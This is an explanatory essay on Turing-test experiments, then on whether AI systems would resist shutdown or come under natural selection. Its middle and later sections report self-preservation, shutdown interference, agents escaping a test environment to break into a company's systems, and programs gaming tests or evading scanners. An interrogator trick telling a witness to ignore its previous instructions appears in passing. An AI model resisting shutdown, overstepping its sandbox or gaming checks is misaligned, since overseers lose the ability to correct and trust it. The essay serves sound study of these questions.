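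These instructions raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Developers train models to give clear, correct and helpful answers, and people now expect such answers from an AI.

One might object that a machine that needs so much help has not really passed. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, by saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good replies, but the people who wrote the prompt still did part of the work. They had chosen it as the best of five in an earlier trial, and the models did not find an equally good strategy when they knew only the goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly distinguishes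 being able to appear human from being able to work out what that would take.

### Why mistakes and ignorance seemed human

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked about sums, chess and sonnets. Only 12% of the games that Jones and Bergen ran included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, and in half of the games they asked about things like opinions, feelings and experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and a model can imitate that writing. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or used a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. But few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

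Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on what the witness didn't know, as when one interrogator chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Interrogators can now identify a language model because it knows too much, although a machine in 1950 would probably have been identified by its ignorance. A typing error or a wrong answer therefore makes a witness seem more human. ELIZA also benefited because some interrogators thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic.

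This helps explain how a machine could seem more human than real people. Interrogators can only compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. A student who writes in careful, complete sentences may fit the idea of an AI, and the human witnesses, unlike GPT-4.5, had not been told to act like a teenager who uses slang. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions. No personal characteristic reliably predicted who would be a good interrogator, including how much people knew about language models and how often they used chatbots.

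A success rate of 73% also shows that GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from the people it played against. Interrogators were responding to a real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen point out that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed, so such a difference does not necessarily mean that GPT-4.5 failed.

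### Missing traces and missed traces

A judge might fail to tell a machine's writing from a person's for two reasons. The writing may contain no trace of its origin, so nobody could do better than guess. Or it may contain a trace that the judge misses or misreads, like a forged banknote that fools a shopkeeper but not a bank's scanner. An ordinary Turing test gives the same result in both cases.

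In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate them. They used written answers to questions about eight short stories, not live conversations. The stories involved things like lies, irony and misunderstandings, and the questions were about what a character was thinking or doing. Nobody told the models to imitate people. The researchers used only fully correct answers, because a wrong one would have been a clue to whether a person or a model wrote it. In the first set, GPT-4 had given 119 correct answers out of 120, while people had given 295 out of 400.

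Each of 3,824 people then read one story with two answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the person's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

Zhao and colleagues looked for traces of machine writing by measuring 12 features of each answer, including its length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. Using these features, a simple statistical classifier could tell GPT-4's answers from people's 98.3% of the time and GPT-5's 92.5% of the time. GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, though the classifier could still usually tell the difference.

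The next table shows how well the judges used them. A score of 0 means the judge was guessing, and a negative score means the judge was usually wrong. A judge who scores 1 and favours neither the first nor the second answer is right about 69% of the time.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
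| The same model looking for the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model looking for the person's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Judges did better than chance in every case, but only slightly when they looked for the person's answer beside one from GPT-5. This was partly because they relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and judges rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, yet many judges still went by length and made little use of two better clues, GPT-5's denser punctuation and its lack of typing errors. Judges who often used chatbots relied more on these two clues when looking for the AI's answer.

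GPT-4 was a poor judge because it tended to pick the longer answer whether it was looking for the person's or the AI's. GPT-5 was much better than people at both tasks, but it did not describe its own method accurately. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, although its choices showed that it treated detail as a sign of a person.

Commas and typing errors reveal who wrote an answer but very little about how the writer understood the story, and they are easy to fake. GPT-5 was not imitating anyone, so a persona prompt that asked for typing errors might have lowered the classifier's 92.5% considerably.

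### Detectors on the live conversations

Models that imitated people also left signs that programs could detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could pick the human witness in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 76%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, in 89%.

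The persona prompt fooled both the language models and people. When the witness had no persona, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 93% and people 69%. With a persona, these figures fell to 59%, 58% and 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. Detectors of this kind estimate how likely a language model would be to produce each successive piece of the text, and playing a slangy teenager does not seem to remove the pattern they detect. The pattern involves more than word frequencies, because a program that used only those did no better than guessing.

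However, GPTZero detects language models, not machines in general. It was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. The best judges are also newer than the models they judged, so they may have seen some of those models' writing in training. They might do worse against witnesses of their own generation.

### Imitating one particular person

A machine that can pass for a human may still fail to pass for a particular person, especially with people who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats with two players and must decide which one is a certain friend. The players discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid trick questions about private memories.

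People found it hard to tell a friend from an imitator even without a machine. In ten groups of three friends, one friend imitated another, and the third identified the right one in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built a machine to imitate the study's lead author. For each reply, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received his personality test results, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography, and relevant passages from an archive of about 434,000 messages. Interrogators who knew him chose the machine over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the machine played against him, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. None of these results is statistically distinguishable from guessing, so they cannot show whether the machine imitates him better than a friend does or is less convincing than he is.

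The interrogators commented that the machine had learned his expressions but overdid them, with too many emojis and the same opening three times. It used "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. When one friend called the players incompetent, the machine didn't object, and the friend said that the real man would have. It also failed to respond to a mention of New Orleans, where he and the friend had been to a bachelor party. The prompt, which told the model to stay on topic, may explain some of this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. Even so, only 6 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, so a machine can pass as human even when its imitation of a particular person is doubtful.

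### Models that imitate one another

Language models can replace people in the Turing test, both as the judge and as the one being imitated. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. Its partner is either another copy of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it, and the judge must tell which. The imitator passes if the judge is right no more than half the time, plus a small margin. The researchers ran 2,160 games among nine models.

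They scored each model on how often it succeeded as imitator and as judge. The resulting ranking was close to those from standard ability tests, although the game has no fixed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 77%, and the small model Ministral 8B had the lowest, 45%. Models that were good at one role were not always good at the other. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91% of the time, more than any other model, but was right only 55% of the time as a judge.

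The judges' questions may partly explain why the scores followed ability. Most judges looked for a model's characteristic style, but about 63% of games also included questions on subjects such as maths, logic, science or coding, which are much harder to answer by copying someone's manner. More questions also helped good judges. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. The people in Jones and Bergen's games gained much less from extra time, perhaps because small talk gave them so little evidence.

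A capable machine can fail this test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a judge that asks for a password known only to its own copies. Even a clever imitator would always fail unless it had met a copy beforehand and asked for the password. In some games the researchers let the imitator question a copy of its target first. This made Gemini's imitation of Claude nearly perfect but made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated whatever it had just noticed. The imitation of the lead author was also exaggerated.

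### Humanlike behaviour and humanlike thinking

These experiments are good evidence that a language model with suitable instructions can behave like a person in a short written conversation, well enough that most people cannot pick out the machine. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks alone could not achieve this, since a machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. This is partly right. Bad spelling would not make a witness seem human if it lost track of the conversation, and ELIZA, which relied on evasive replies, scored low. But when both witnesses make sense, a small difference in style may decide the verdict. Giving the human witnesses the same persona prompt would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from style.

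Passing these games is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers regard success in casual versions of the test as a sign of intelligence in any robust sense. Other achievements, such as proving theorems, are better evidence of what language models can do. The games were also far easier than the oral examination Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest trying conversations of several hours, expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback.

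The test cannot settle whether the models think like people, as the results with and without a persona show. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% of the time without it, though the model's weights were the same. The prompt changed the calculations that the network performed, but a few lines about slang and spelling are unlikely to have made its thinking twice as humanlike.

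## Would machines without an evolutionary past want to survive and dominate?

A language model can play a machine that begs people not to switch it off, just as it can play a slangy teenager, so its words alone would not show whether it wanted anything. People want to live because ancestors who did not mind dying left fewer descendants, and language models have no such ancestors. Some scientists conclude that machines will have no will to survive unless somebody gives them one. Others think that almost any machine with a goal would have a reason to keep running, whatever its origins.

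### Intelligence without instincts

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Like horns, this ability evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, but neither creates a wish for power. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

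Zador and LeCun also draw on other clever animals to suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males fight, competing for females.

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human reasoning comes with goals such as defeating rivals because natural selection is competitive. In Pinker's view, people who expect the same of machines have mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for a feature of intelligence itself.

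Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. An animal's goals are drives that persist in every situation and belong to a self it tries to preserve, whereas a machine's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. Boudry makes a similar point about deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns understands nothing, but the genes for those patterns spread because the patterns fooled predators, so the genes benefited from the deception. A language model in use gets no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry therefore calls its falsehoods only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot's declaration of love is only the appearance of love.

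This is a good reason not to assume that a lying model is looking after itself. But a model's behaviour affects its future more than Boudry suggests. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including successful deception, and companies keep the versions that users like. Developers also do not write a language model's goals into it line by line, although Boudry writes that these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them.

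In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler makes the more limited claim that AI systems do not develop an organism's drives by default. Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that kept themselves alive long enough to reproduce. AI development instead selects weights, network designs and training methods for how well they perform on the task, and nothing in this process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Developers also increasingly combine dozens of models that start on demand, do one job and stop, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, and even that some could come to protect themselves.

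Drexler adds that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerously independent, so showing that some designs avoid this is enough to refute their claim of inevitability. Companies might still choose other designs, because many customers want a system that can work for a long time without supervision.

### The chess robot and its off switch

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He said that unless its designers took great care, a powerful enough robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, resisting shutdown, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

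Omohundro (2016) explains in the talk *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it cannot play when it is off. It should also try to get more computing power, which would help it play better, and resist changes to its goal, which would make it play less chess. It would not need an instinct to do any of this. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these tendencies drives and predicts that advanced AI of any design will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

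Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. Disabling the switch would take as long as five games, leaving 995. If the robot's only goal is to play as many games as possible, disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance that the owner will use it is above 0.5%, because leaving it working would then give fewer than 995 expected games. The robot can reach this conclusion without fearing death or having anything against its owner.

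The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom borrows a human example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning.

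The thesis has limits. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, so we cannot infer from it which goals a trained machine is likely to have.

Pinker says much the same about intelligence and goals. Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun that a machine need not value survival for its own sake, but they disagree about whether this makes machines safe. Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

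Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People fill in tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble they would otherwise face could interfere with most of their plans. A machine might avoid shutdown for a similar reason. If it could copy itself, it might have no reason to protect any one copy, as long as others kept working towards the goal.

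Such a machine could also end up dominating people without wanting status or enjoying power, because matter and energy are useful for almost any large project and people might get in the way. Even a machine with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps checking the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no other use for the resources. But he also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or that have rivals as powerful as themselves.

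Pinker considers stories of this kind self-refuting, because they require an AI clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what people meant. This criticism is fair for stories in which the machine misreads an instruction, but Bostrom's machine could understand exactly what people wanted and still have a different goal.

### What the argument assumes

The argument from useful intermediate aims applies only to certain kinds of system.

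| Assumption | A system that fits | A system that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on a goal | A robot that tries to win at chess | A program that only answers questions about chess |
| Its goal concerns the future | A robot that wants to win as many games as possible | A robot that cares only about its next move |
| Its plans take account of itself | A robot that can work out what would happen if it were off | A program that considers only the pieces on the board |
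| No other goal outweighs staying on | A robot that cares only about chess | A robot that cares more about obeying its owner |

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and looks many moves ahead, but nothing in its planning would lead it to protect the computer it runs on, because its plans contain only chess positions. Skill at planning is therefore not enough to make a machine protect itself if its plans don't include the machine.

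Drexler concentrates on the first assumption and points out that many people leave it out. A system can describe or reason about a goal without acting on it. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's robot wants to keep playing, but a network rewarded for winning might play well when somebody starts a game and otherwise do nothing.

A machine may not be able to do long and difficult work without becoming more like Omohundro's robot. The online post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links this ability to wanting. An agent that spends a day repairing software will meet crashed programs and missing files, and it has to keep finding ways round them, which from the outside looks a lot like wanting to finish. One objection in the discussion is that a person can work out a plan for destroying the world without wanting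 to carry it out. The reply is that planners need not want that particular result, but this doesn't show that they could plan without wanting anything.

Shutdown is an obstacle for an agent in the middle of a long task. But the agent may have an interest in staying on only until the task ends, and developers can reward it for stopping when told to. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think that such training must fail. It does suggest that developers should deliberately train agents to accept shutdown, especially as they train them to work for longer without help.

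### Contraception and the goals of trained machines

Zador and LeCun assume that intelligence will serve the goals we set. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can set those goals reliably. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as summarised in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, compares training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet people happily use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect a better result from training language models.

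Among our ancestors, sex often led to children, so selection could favour a desire for sex without producing any desire to maximise descendants. Contraception then allowed people to have sex without having children, and many chose to do so. In the same way, a model might learn to pursue something that accompanied reward during training, and continue to pursue it when it no longer came with reward.

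Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this comparison mixes up two levels of learning. Natural selection changes genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small changes a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion changes before natural selection makes its next adjustment. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself at every step. To reproduce the evolutionary case, a developer would have to build a system that learns by its own rules, give it a billion times as much learning as the developer's own process provides, and leave it unsupervised.

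Pope also argues that each person starts learning afresh, rather than being trained in the ancestral world and then released into the modern one. A modern person who uses contraception grew up with it, so that person and a distant ancestor behave differently because they learned from different experiences. The fear about AI, by contrast, is that a single trained system will change its behaviour in new surroundings. Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a much better guide to machine learning.

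Another difference favours Pope. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about what people want, and training can draw on that knowledge.

These are strong objections to treating contraception as a forecast, but they do not show that gradient descent avoids the same kind of failure. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the character it controlled often ran past the coin to the end. Gradient descent had adjusted this network directly, so the failure does not require Pope's two levels. But the failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, which supports Pope's view that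 developers can correct such mistakes.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also disputes Pope's claim that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress once we understand why human abilities suddenly took off and see that the cause is absent from AI. It argues that explaining one episode does not make the rest of evolution irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. This is right, but a comparison is still useful only to the extent that the two cases share causes.

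*Natural selection vs gradient descent* offers a weaker lesson that seems safe. A model trained on a reward will not necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. Evolution illustrates this, but other examples would do so equally well. We cannot infer from it how often training goes wrong or how far the resulting goals will be from the intended ones. Even the human case is mixed, since most people who use contraception also have children at some point and care about them a great deal.

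In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between natural selection and gradient descent make machines less likely to share human values. Natural selection had to fit its instructions into a small genome, and the simplest way to make people look like good friends was often to make them good friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model. The model may therefore learn what friends say without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

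This is a good reason not to judge a model's motives by how friendly it sounds. It also makes the contraception example less useful, because the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about one from the outcome of the other. The argument does not settle what a model that only sounds friendly would actually want, if anything.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* offers a comparison that falls between these positions. Dog breeding has mostly produced animals that are fairly safe to live with, and developers, like breeders, can inspect and correct what they have made. But breeders could select only for traits they could observe, and developers have the same problem with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

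### Fear of death as something learned

A third way machines could acquire self-protective behaviour is by imitating people, which requires neither natural selection nor a plan that depends on staying on. Language models learn from the writing of people who value their lives, compete for power and make long-term plans. Drexler points out that models learn these patterns and can reproduce them when the context calls for them. He calls this the mimicry channel.

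The text from which models learn includes stories about machines. Zador and LeCun complain that science fiction has made it seem almost a law of nature that a clever computer will do anything to survive, and they mention HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Because of such stories, a model continuing a scene about an AI facing shutdown has many examples of what the AI does next. If Marks and colleagues are right that an assistant is a character, it could fear death because characters usually do.

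Drexler thinks such patterns differ from an animal's drives because they depend on context and are easier to change. He gives no experiments to support this, though the large effects of persona prompts fit his view well. A context-dependent pattern can still be dangerous, because a model that plays a threatened computer may have real access to files and email accounts.

Learning to imitate human writing also need not make a model selfish. People have written about parents who die for their children and soldiers who hold a bridge so that others can escape. A model could learn to accept shutdown as easily as to resist it, depending on the character that training brings out.

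### What models do when they face shutdown

Researchers have staged situations to test whether models accept shutdown. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes one that Geoffrey Hinton has retold. The researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and would shut the chatbot down. The email also spelled out a way to avoid the shutdown. Hinton concluded that such models "want to survive like we do". But when the magazine asked him whether the model Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that an intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see the need for self-preservation, which is Omohundro's explanation and involves no instinct.

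The test result fits several explanations equally well. The chatbot had an overriding goal that it couldn't achieve if it was shut down, so staying on was useful. The scenario also read like a dramatic story in which it was obvious what would happen next. And the chatbot may have guessed that the people who wrote such a detailed email were hoping for a particular response.

In less dramatic tests, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown procedure in order to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. How often they did so depended heavily on how clearly the instructions told them to allow shutdown, whether the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake, and other details of wording. A fixed drive like an animal's hunger would not vary this much with the wording of a request,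 so the results are evidence against such a drive. They do not show which of the other explanations is correct, because new wording can change both how a model interprets its task and what sort of story it seems to be in.

Behaviour outside staged tests is also hard to interpret. A reader of Boudry's essay points to a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader sees this as self-preservation in practice, though without malice or ego. But an agent trying only to complete its task might have done the same things, and had no further drive to preserve itself once the task was done.

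Better experiments would change one thing at a time. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should accept it once the task is done, or when another system will finish it equally well. If the model is imitating stories, its behaviour should depend on how closely the scene resembles one, even when shutdown has no effect on its task. A model seeking reward should respond mainly to signs that it is being graded, as Hacker Opus did. A drive more like an animal's survival instinct would appear in all these conditions. Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable, since a model that misdescribes how it adds two numbers may also misdescribe why it resists shutdown.

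These explanations are compatible. A model might learn from novels that machines resist shutdown, and reinforcement learning might then strengthen that behavior because models that stayed on finished more tasks. Neither process requires machines to reproduce. Boudry, who thinks today's models don't want much, accepts that millions of rounds of natural selection outside human control could give machines an instinct for self-preservation.

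## Could machines come under natural selection of their own?

Since about 1990, researchers have put small computer programs under natural selection by letting them copy themselves inside closed systems. These programs are far simpler than a language model, but they show what can happen when nobody decides which programs leave copies.

### Parasites that nobody designed

The ecologist Tom Ray built one of the first such systems, Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself into free computer memory. The system introduced occasional random errors, and when the memory filled up, it deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that malfunctioned. Ray didn't give the programs a task or score them, so a program's fitness depended only on how well it survived and copied itself.

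Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Some had only 45 instructions because they had lost the ones for copying, and these parasites, which Ray had not designed, reproduced by running the copying instructions of a longer neighbour. Longer programs then evolved that the parasites could not exploit, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves. None of these programs could plan. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer whose instructions ordinary machines could not run, so the programs could not spread beyond it.

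Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, adds an element of breeding. Its programs also copy themselves, but they get extra processing time for doing calculations the experimenters have chosen. In an experiment that Richard Lenski and colleagues published in 2003, the hardest calculation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the experimenters rewarded only that calculation, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

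In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which evolved programs met a goal as written but not as intended. Simulated creatures that had to move fast evolved into tall towers that fell over. A program that had to match a file of correct answers deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a match.

Ofria had a similar problem when he tried to stop Avida programs from copying themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that did the speed-raising calculations only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing.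 The test deleted only the faster programs it detected, so it favoured programs whose speed was harder to detect.

### Does competition between companies count?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries is enough to bring AI systems under natural selection, even if they never escape human control. He applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Developers make many systems with different goals and abilities, which provides variation. New systems resemble older ones because developers copy weights, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. Customers adopt some systems more than others, which creates differences in fitness.

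Hendrycks then argues that this process will favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks compares this with two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if nobody planned the entanglement.

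Hendrycks also expects a system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one that never breaks it, because it has all the law-abiding system's options and some illegal ones. A company that prefers the law-abiding system may lose business to a less scrupulous rival. Natural selection sometimes favours helping others, especially relatives or partners who return the favour, but he doubts that this would protect people from machines that no longer needed them. He accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition.

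Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he cites the move from hand-written programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that breeding can too, and it has produced many meek, obedient dogs. To distinguish such cases, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book that places populations on several scales from marginal to fully Darwinian.

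| | Fully Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including those of rivals |
| Who or what decides which variants reproduce | Survival and reproduction in an environment that nobody directs | Developers, customers and regulators |

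Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection partway through. He uses a definition that includes breeding to show that AI meets the conditions, but then predicts selfishness from examples such as lions, whose reproduction nobody controls. Hendrycks knew about the distinction and set it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is decisive for predictions, and the example of dogs supports them.

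They accept that bred machines could be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed machines as weapons. But they think competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI has more uses than an aeroplane, can fail in more ways, and is harder for engineers to understand.

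The comparison with airlines works only for faults that customers notice and dislike. Plane crashes make the news, but users often enjoy flattery, and their approval probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering even though OpenAI controlled its release. Darwin called a similar process unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best. A market could therefore favour systems that are hard to replace, as Hendrycks fears, without anyone choosing that trait. But as long as people control reproduction, they can reverse a mistake once they notice it, as OpenAI did.

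### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario, except that its environment was closed. *Evolvable AI* argues that some AI research is moving towards ecosystems, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the machine's agents reproduce according to their scores on tests that people chose, so it is a breeder scenario.

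The paper also warns that breeding may not keep AI under control. Farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk or wool, which do not help an animal escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. Boudry answers that engineers have been improving chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program deals only with chess, whereas an agent that can write software and use the internet has some of the skills it would need to get round its controls. Breeders can also select directly for obedience, as Belyaev did with foxes, if they can tell an obedient animal from one that only behaves well when watched.

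*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the paper's best argument, which is that any incomplete attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a scanner. A clean-up using that scanner deletes 99.9% of the visible copies and none of the hidden ones. About 1,000 visible copies and 100 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 0.01% to about 9%. If the survivors multiply back to a million at equal rates, a second clean-up leaves about 900 visible copies and 91,000 hidden ones, so the scanner can no longer detect about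 99% of the copies.

A perfect scanner would have ended the outbreak the first time. There would also have been no hidden type to spread if the programs had copied themselves exactly. When copying is exact, this kind of resistance needs another source of variation, such as agents that rewrite their own code. The programs would not have to be clever. The Centre points out that even the simple rabies virus has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

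Another disagreement concerns models whose weights anyone can download. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, so many users copy and modify these models for their own purposes that the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares the users to medieval farmers, who bred crops and dogs in many directions without a central plan, and argues that such varied aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is plausible for the average system, but a single careless release of a self-copying program might start an outbreak even if nearly all users bred harmless systems.

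In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, with a reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argued that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They added that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

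In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits, for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. But an AI agent could be copied thousands of times in a day, far faster than dogs can breed, so breeders could make more mistakes without serious harm. Boudry also objects that precaution has downsides. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution caused many deaths. This is a good reason to compare the downsides of particular rules, some of which would be small. A ban on releasing self-copying agents, which Boudry supports, would leave most useful AI untouched.

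Escaped AI systems might also keep much of their training at first, as feral dogs keep some tame behavior. A reader of Boudry's essay on brooms points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. How long the AI systems kept their training would depend on whether it helped or hindered their copying.

### When AI systems design their successors

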